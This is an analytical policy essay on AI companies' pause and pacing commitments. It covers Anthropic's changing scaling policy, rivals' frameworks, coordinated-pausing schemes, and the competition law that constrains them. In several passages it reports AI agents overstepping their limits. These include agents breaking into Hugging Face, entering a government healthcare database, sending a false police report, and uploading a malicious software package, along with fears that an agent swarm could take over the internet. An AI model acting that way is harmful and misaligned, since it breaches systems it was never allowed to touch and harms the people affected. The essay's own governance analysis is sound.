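Shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to break a pause promise. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A special share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term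 Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Directors who chose to pause would therefore have a good legal defence and little reason to fear that investors would remove them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the structure could lead some investors to discount the stock, which would be a modest price for the freedom to pause.

So the founders could pause if they wanted to. The listing mostly affects how much they would want to and how strongly everyone else would object.

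### Would rivals carry on?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence for the second premise. In the experiment, pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only from a taste for risk. The results may not carry over from laboratory volunteers to chief executives, although executives have far more to lose by falling behind.

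The same result supports an objection. If people copy their opponents, some rivals race only because the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so the prisoner's dilemma leaves out one of the main drawbacks of racing. Events in September 2026 offer a little support. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and according to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

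But a company can agree that everyone should slow down without giving anything up or promising to go first. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down alone. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company had said in June that it would be good "for the world to have the option" of a pause, which is different from one company pausing alone.

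A rival that wants to reciprocate also has to know that a company has paused, and from outside, a company that has stopped training looks much like one that is between releases. So the second premise seems right about how companies behave now, but it is weaker as a claim about what they would do if they could check on each other.

### Does stopping alone reduce the risk?

In the two-company game, stopping alone cuts the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent. The argument for such a small reduction is that the remaining company can cause the same catastrophe by itself. Some people think the risk could even rise, because a careful company that stops leaves the frontier to others. This was part of Anthropic's reasoning when it dropped its pause promise.

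The objection to calling a unilateral pause promise empty is that many of the dangers come from each company separately. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of the AI race, ties the risk to the individual developer that ignores safety. That is too optimistic for a runaway superintelligence or a pandemic, but it is close to the truth for some of the accidents of 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI developers, alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A developer that stops running its most dangerous agents prevents its own accidents of this kind, whatever its rivals do.

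In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger also depends on the most capable firm, so a pause by a clear leader lowers the risk until someone catches up, while a pause by the company in second place does not. The leading companies are within a few months of each other, so the benefit won't last long. An AI model that is already ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause.

With a catastrophe cost of 500, a company facing a racing rival should pause if doing so cuts the risk from 20 percent to below about 13.7 percent. With a cost of 100, no reduction is enough. Even if a unilateral pause eliminated the risk, the company would get only 10, its small share of the prize, compared with 20 for racing. Doubts about the third premise can therefore keep the promise from being empty only at a company that already assigns a very high cost to catastrophe.

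### What a broken promise could cost

If a company's even share of the game's prize, 50, is worth $1.5 trillion, the value investors put on Anthropic, then the penalty of 26.6 that sustains a mutual pause is about $800 billion. The penalty of 59.6 that makes a unilateral promise hold is about $1.8 trillion, more than the whole company is worth. These conversions are crude, but they give the right order of magnitude. A state fine of $1 million is roughly a millionth of either penalty.

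Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a seriously misleading statement in its registration documents without proving intent to deceive. The Act caps recovery at the offer price, so investors in Anthropic's offering could recover at most roughly the $81.3 billion it raised, or about 2.7 on the game's scale. For later statements, investors generally have to prove a loss and either intent or recklessness.

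If a company breaks a pause promise and makes money by doing so, its shareholders have no loss to sue over. They would have a better case if the breach led to an accident and the share price collapsed. Companies can also protect themselves by describing the risk in advance. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and adds that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, so a buyer of its shares could hardly claim not to have been warned.

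Investors might have more reason to sue over a pause than over a breach. Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If so, a long voluntary halt would shock shareholders more than a broken promise would. Securities law punishes companies for misleading people, and a company can comply with it by promising less.

Courts take AI companies' public statements to customers seriously. Subscribers sued Anthropic over how much use of Claude its expensive plans included, and a federal magistrate judge in California let part of the case proceed because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports Anthropic's defence that the customers had ignored what its terms stated. A company accused of breaking a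 pause promise would surely say the same, and most safety frameworks are worded loosely enough to support that defence. Customers can put a price on usage they didn't get, but it is much harder to say what a subscriber loses when a company fails to stop a training run, particularly if the result is a better product.

In a November 2026 lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups are seeking an injunction, a court order against the conduct they object to, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The complaint opens with the companies' accidents and their leaders' own warnings about extinction rather than with broken pause promises. An injunction could matter far more than damages because it could stop work. It could also bind all five rivals at once, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of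 pausing for each. But a judge would have to be willing to halt frontier AI development under a general consumer law, and I doubt that many would be.

Staff can threaten to leave if a company breaks its pause promise, and the threat matters because researchers are scarce and their departures attract attention. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes the alarm in September after an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay appeared within days. Martin treats that essay as the most immediate cause of the wider debate, and the summer's hacking incidents and evidence of misuse as earlier causes, so it is hard to say how much one resignation added. The threat is probably most effective when many people leave together over a clear breach, but a company can avoid a clear breach by revising its policy before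 the tripwire is triggered.

The listing gives staff conflicting incentives. They could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, and someone with that money in the bank can better afford to resign on principle. But the other 90 percent of their shares is still worth more if the company stays ahead.

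Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so its reputation should have more to lose from a broken pause promise than its competitors' would. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. Anthropic removed its pause promise in February 2026, the same month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, and by June it was valued at $965 billion. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement from scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders attacking the company's safety branding. Anthropic priced its shares above the expected range that same day. Its fast revenue growth could have hidden real damage to its reputation, but the effect would have to be small compared with the rise in its valuation.

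A promise of a shorter pause needs a smaller penalty. Suppose the pause is short enough that a company which stops alone still expects 45 of the prize, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if both companies race, 19 if one pauses and 18 if both do. With a catastrophe cost of 100, racing gains a company only 2.55, whatever its rival does, and a penalty of 5.1 is enough. That is still about $150 billion, nearly twice the maximum that buyers in Anthropic's offering could recover. The existing penalties are far too small to hold a company to a long pause, but they might hold it to one that barely affects its market share, such as the pause OpenAI imposed on some of its work with Astra in August.

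## What AI companies did with their pause promises

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The first four included a promise to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped the promise in the fifth version and has not restored it. It never reported having to act on the promise while it was in force. Nine months after dropping it, the company delayed its next big training run.

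### The promise and its early amendments

The original policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to apply the required safeguards. The pause covered training as well as release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version to include the promise, describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

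Anthropic's pause commitment always had an escape clause, and GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause in a footnote, making the pause depend on what rivals did. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

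In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the announcement of the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it was keeping its commitment, but the update made the commitment less likely to apply. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards, much as in the early proposals for a conditional pause. Anthropic turned that tripwire into a "checkpoint", which led only to more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough at the original threshold to require stricter safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one.

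Some of these changes were reasonable. Fixed tests go out of date, and the 2024 update also added Anthropic's first threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But a company can weaken a pause promise without rewording it, and outsiders have to read the changelog to notice.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. For a later level, it had promised security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model weights, but it now only recommends this. Anthropic replaced the pause with risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals, outside review and an appendix about competitors.

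Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must describe the threats, the evidence about its models and the safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The report also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. If Anthropic concludes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare itself with its rivals, explain what it gains by continuing and report what it has done to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both approve.

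The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds an argument from eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude. Readers learn far more from these judgements than from a statement that the model is below a threshold, but no combination of them obliges anybody to stop, as a tripwire would.

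Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself on and says are not hard commitments. Anthropic has met several of them. By April 2026 it had started its experimental security projects and finished a report on its data retention. It also aimed to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished the system on 6 October, nearly three months early. The roadmap seems to work as a management tool, although a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

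Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report, have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block anything.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose when it cuts material from a public report. But it also lets the company show the complete text to as few as 200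 employees, whereas all staff with ordinary clearance could read it before. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. A prosecutor trying to enforce the company's Responsible Scaling Policy would probably first have to argue that the policy counts as a framework under the law.

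### When Anthropic would still delay

The appendix on competitors contains what remains of Anthropic's pause commitment. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the AI-research threshold, and describes two situations in which the company promises to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
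| Rivals are careful | "all competitors" with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs no more to adopt, but it does not promise to delay while doing so.

Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead when it builds such a model and can't show that the model is safe. It must pause until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, which would take three months at most. That could be long enough to finish the remaining safety work, but if the work takes a year, Anthropic can resume with most of it unfinished.

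The table omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are within a few months of one another and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor careful rivals, so it has not committed to delay. An unconditional promise would have covered this situation, but Anthropic thinks stopping alone in it would do harm.

Anthropic can also continue when it is in doubt. Its first promise applies only if there is "clear evidence" and its second only if there is "strong evidence", and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. Under US nuclear rules, by contrast, doubt about whether an operator can protect the public is grounds for closing the plant.

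For every other case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. That leaves the decision entirely to the company.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds proved ambiguous, so reaching one didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards needed at the highest levels may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

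The policy relies on another argument, that if careful developers stop, the ones with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic rewrote its promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledges had "not yet arisen".

Many critics were angrier about how Anthropic had presented its old promise than about the new policy. GovAI says the company gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. Anthropic staff had contributed to that impression, notably in the 2023 post that presented these policies as pauses "done right". Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly concedes the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but that the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments.

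He is right about the text, at least after 2024. But the whole promise depended on a condition in a footnote, while the summary at the front described a public commitment. People who joined, invested in or publicly defended the company because of that summary have a fair complaint.

GovAI viewed the rewrite negatively at first, then more favourably. It sees three ways Anthropic could have handled the prospect of reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option was to drop the promise openly beforehand and explain why. GovAI prefers this option because a promise that a company doesn't intend to keep misleads the people who rely on it.

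Openly revising a promise is clearly better than silently breaking it, but GovAI also sees drawbacks in the revision. Stopping work hurts a company, so a company that does it gives credible evidence that it thinks the danger is serious, and this might prompt governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the model's release anyway won't have the same effect. Rivals that had copied Anthropic's policy might also drop their promises without adding the new reports. GovAI worried less about losing the pause promise because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

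The three options also leave out a more modest promise, such as a pause of up to two months if the company reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. A pause that short is far less damaging to a company than an open-ended one, and Anthropic could have kept such a promise without losing its place in the race, as its delay in November suggests.

### What rivals promised

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

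OpenAI's clause is tighter in some ways than Anthropic's old footnote. It depends on whether another company has released a model, which outsiders can check more easily than whether a company is "on track" to pass a threshold. OpenAI would also have to announce the change, so critics could challenge it. The last condition is weak because it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer with a dangerous model. If that developer has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with very few, and only its own judgement about overall risk would hold it to more.

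Other companies made their promises depend on rivals in less obvious ways. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level. But a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so the halt may never apply if a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible. xAI's August 2025 framework allows the company to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. This provision covers systems already in use and doesn't require xAI to halt the training of a new one.

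In a study published in December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria it had drawn up based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy of pausing development when it couldn't achieve the necessary safeguards, and not resuming until it could. No company scored above 50 percent on that criterion, including Anthropic, which had not yet rewritten its framework and still had its pause promise.

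METR had found a condition for halting in eight of the twelve company policies it examined that year, so SaferAI's low marks must partly reflect vague promises rather than missing ones. A company that says it will stop if risks become unacceptable, without saying who decides or what would change the decision, tells its rivals and the public very little. SaferAI graded what companies had written, but several of the most notable examples of restraint in 2026 had little to do with the written frameworks.

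### A threshold met

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its AI-research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a big acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In the 10 November version, it based its declaration on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold on its own.

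Acting on a forecast is sensible because measurements can show that research has sped up only after it has done so. The measured acceleration was also very close to the threshold, which is a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not.

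One week before that date, Anthropic had made the threshold harder to reach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared the pace of progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires progress to be twice as fast as both that expected pace and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. The trend must also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration; in April, it was enough that the trend "could" do so. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress with AI's help didn't qualify. The reason is respectable, but a reactor operator whose readings were this close to a limit couldn't have changed the limit without asking the regulator.

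Under the 2025 policy, the equivalent threshold came with required safeguards and a promise not to train or deploy without them. In November 2026, meeting it required security research, logging, alignment tests and a report. It is unclear whether the rule requiring outside review applies yet, because it refers to reports that cover a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic based its finding on future models.

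The appendix also did not clearly require a delay. To trigger that requirement, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, but OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its High rating for AI self-improvement that same month. The alternative was strong evidence that every rival that would soon have one could argue convincingly that catastrophic risk was contained.

### The six-week delay

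On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training the next generation, and needed at least six weeks to improve both. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

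Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Models already on sale stayed available.

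The delay looks a lot like a conditional pause. Anthropic stopped a specified piece of work because its safeguards weren't good enough, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. But Anthropic hasn't published the standard it wants to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met that standard. It could start training in January with its security half finished without breaking any stated commitment.

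Meeting the threshold may have contributed to the delay. The timing suggests a connection, and the delay is meant to improve security and alignment, which the company's plan for that threshold also covers. But the plan does not include a halt, and Amodei described the delay as a voluntary decision. Perhaps meeting the threshold persuaded managers that they needed more time, in which case the tripwire alerted them but left the response to their discretion.

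Some readers doubted that there was a pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and computing power for post-training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that the company could hardly fake a delay so publicly without an employee exposing it. A third pointed to the reassigned researchers, which is the best evidence available because moving them takes them off other work, whatever the computers are doing. Embedded evaluators could settle the question, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some.

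Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because share prices move for many reasons and the company had been listed for less than two weeks. But the rise is still hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will punish any slowdown.

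The same essay includes something close to a new pause promise. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, but adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He makes no exception for competitors, but the condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, and he names no test result that would change their minds. He also wants Congress to pass a law blocking models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The law would require of every company roughly what Anthropic stopped promising in February.

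### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced in the same essay that, after training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the wait is experimental and that Amodei regards it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

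This two-week wait is a published rule with a trigger, so it depends less on sentiment at the time than the six-week delay does. But it ends after two weeks, whatever anyone learns in that time, which makes it a form of pacing rather than a conditional pause. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, research on new capabilities would go without the latest model for 56 days in total, though it could continue with the previous one. The main benefit may be that staff get two weeks to find problems in a model before it starts helping to build its successor. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, notes that Anthropic wants other companies to slow down too.

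### Rules or discretion?

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Did a published tripwire require it? |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's general release of Mythos Preview | No. Its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks |
| Summer | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its newest models, for two weeks | No. It followed an accident |
| August | Some of OpenAI's internal work with Astra | Largely. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at its Critical level |
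| November | Anthropic's next pretraining run, for at least six weeks | No, though the company had just met a threshold |
| November | Anthropic's use of new frontier models in capability research, for 14 days | No. The company created a new rule |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company using its own discretion. Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at hacking, two months after removing all mention of cyber operations from its policy. The policy would have allowed Anthropic to release the model to everyone. A written list of dangers will always miss some, so it is very useful for managers to be able to act without waiting for a threshold.

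The thresholds may still have had some effect. Anthropic says that because of its policy, it built safeguards against weapons misuse sooner than it otherwise would have. The staff who recommended caution in 2026 had also spent years arguing about thresholds and what should happen at them, and companies with no such history might have shown less restraint. Of the five pauses, only the August one, which was among the smallest, came close to the original idea, in which a company announces a condition in advance and stops work when it is met.

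Because the decision is discretionary, the managers who chose to wait in November can choose differently next time, perhaps when a rival has just released something better. Outsiders will also hear mainly about the delays a company chose, and seldom about those it considered and rejected.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harder test, because the failure was clear without a forecast or a disputed score. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, a serious response that reached further into training than its later measures for Astra. But the company's framework doesn't seem to have required the pause. The April 2025 version calls for a halt in development when a model reaches the Critical level and OpenAI hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical at the time of the break-in. A single successful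 intrusion also wouldn't have met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems.

The other companies' frameworks would have done no better. Gangwar mentions a similar accident at Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Anthropic's policy commits the company to describe in a Risk Report how misaligned models behave in sensitive settings and how it monitors them. Google DeepMind's and Meta's thresholds are based on what a model could do, and xAI's emergency stop applies only when a catastrophe is at stake.

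This gap is strange, since accidents are much easier to observe than capabilities. Logs can usually show whether an AI system entered a computer without permission. Other industries have rules that require a halt after such incidents, such as shutting down a reactor that exceeds a safety limit or immediately stopping biology research that produces an unexpectedly dangerous result.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule now. If one of its models got into an outside system without permission, the company would stop training that model until it had found and fixed the cause and had someone independent check the fix. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that such a halt would be tolerable. But a company facing an automatic halt might run fewer realistic tests or check the logs less carefully. Scientists face a similar temptation under the 2026 biosafety policy, and audits would help in both cases.

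## Pause commitments that depend on what rivals do

A mutual commitment binds each company only if the others are bound too. It removes a company's worst outcome in the two-company game, stopping while its rival races on, and needs less than half the penalty that a unilateral promise does. But if every company promises to stop once the others have, they can all keep their word without anyone stopping. A workable version therefore needs a trigger that stops everyone at once and a way for each company to see that the others have stopped.

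### The coordinated-pausing scheme

The most detailed design comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, written at the research institute GovAI. It has five steps.

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
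4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and builds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

The third step makes one company's failed test a tripwire for the whole industry. The reasoning is that models built in similar ways will probably have similar abilities, so other companies may soon find the same problem in their own models. A company that reported a failure would no longer lose its lead to rivals, so it should be more willing to report one. Companies would also have a reason to share safety research, since a rival's failure would stop them too.

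Besides pausing training, developers would hold back releases, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They couldn't publish the weights of frontier models at all, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are out.

Alaga and Schuett don't settle how dangerous a model must be to fail or which other models count as similar, and both are hard to define. Suppose one company's model fails a hacking test after a new kind of reinforcement learning. A rival with a model of the same size, trained differently, could argue that the failure is irrelevant to its own model, and it would have a strong financial incentive to do so. Restarting would also cause disputes. Companies whose models hadn't failed would want to resume first, and the scheme might require a model to pass harder tests to restart than the ones that triggered the pause.

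The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between companies | An auditor | The other companies, through agreed penalties | The companies together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
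| Law | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to the voluntary one, which is close to what companies already do. A contract is binding, but courts are often reluctant to force companies to do what they agreed to, so a company could break the contract and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. In the two-company game, the penalty that sustained a mutual pause was worth about $800 billion. No company would agree to that, so a contract looks realistic only for short pauses.

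They think the shared auditor is the most promising version. Every company would face the same tests and thresholds, an outsider's tests tend to be less biased than a developer's own, and an auditor with access to the models could partly check compliance. But each company would have to trust one organisation with the power to stop the whole industry. If companies chose different auditors instead, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. The legal version would get the best compliance but take the longest, and companies would lobby to weaken it.

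### What competition law allows

In a pause agreement, competitors agree to make less of something or to make it later, and competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals agree to limit output, courts condemn most such deals without weighing their benefits, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings, but the Court replied that exempting dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act, and that the society should take its argument to Congress.

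In the European Union, the ban on anticompetitive agreements in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers those that limit "technical development", a description that fits a joint pause fairly well. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it must and leaves real competition in place. Companies might make that case for a short pause tied to a specific danger, but they would be making it to a sceptical regulator after they had already agreed to the pause.

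Making a pause conditional on rivals also pausing makes the legal problem worse. A company that announces "we will stop at this level" has acted alone, but if it adds "if you do", it has made something close to an offer, and a rival that then stops may appear to have accepted it.

Companies still have several options that are lawful, or at least much safer. Each company can set its own limit without discussing it with the others, because similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. An auditor can tell every company about a failed test without the companies talking to each other. Rivals can usually write technical safety standards together if the process is open and nobody has to boycott companies that refuse to adopt them. They can also lobby jointly for a law that binds all of them. In the United States, a company unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department beforehand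 whether it would sue.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing to a ready-made antitrust exemption. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, so it is a weak precedent for one that holds back AI development.

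### From pausing to pacing

By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted some coordination. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could soon accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked for US support in developing the tools for an international slowdown, on the grounds that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

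Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within a day.

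Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably that summer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He also thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

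On 30 November he turned the plan into five principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in detail.

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
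3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself with no human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model can help to build the next.
5. A further rule moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei rejects a full pause, and his September essay states that pacing does not mean halting training. Under pacing, a company can keep working within a speed limit without persuading anyone that its models are safe, which it would have to do before ending a pause. A speed limit also applies all the time, so it doesn't depend on a test catching the danger at the right moment, but a company can stay within the limit and still cause a disaster.

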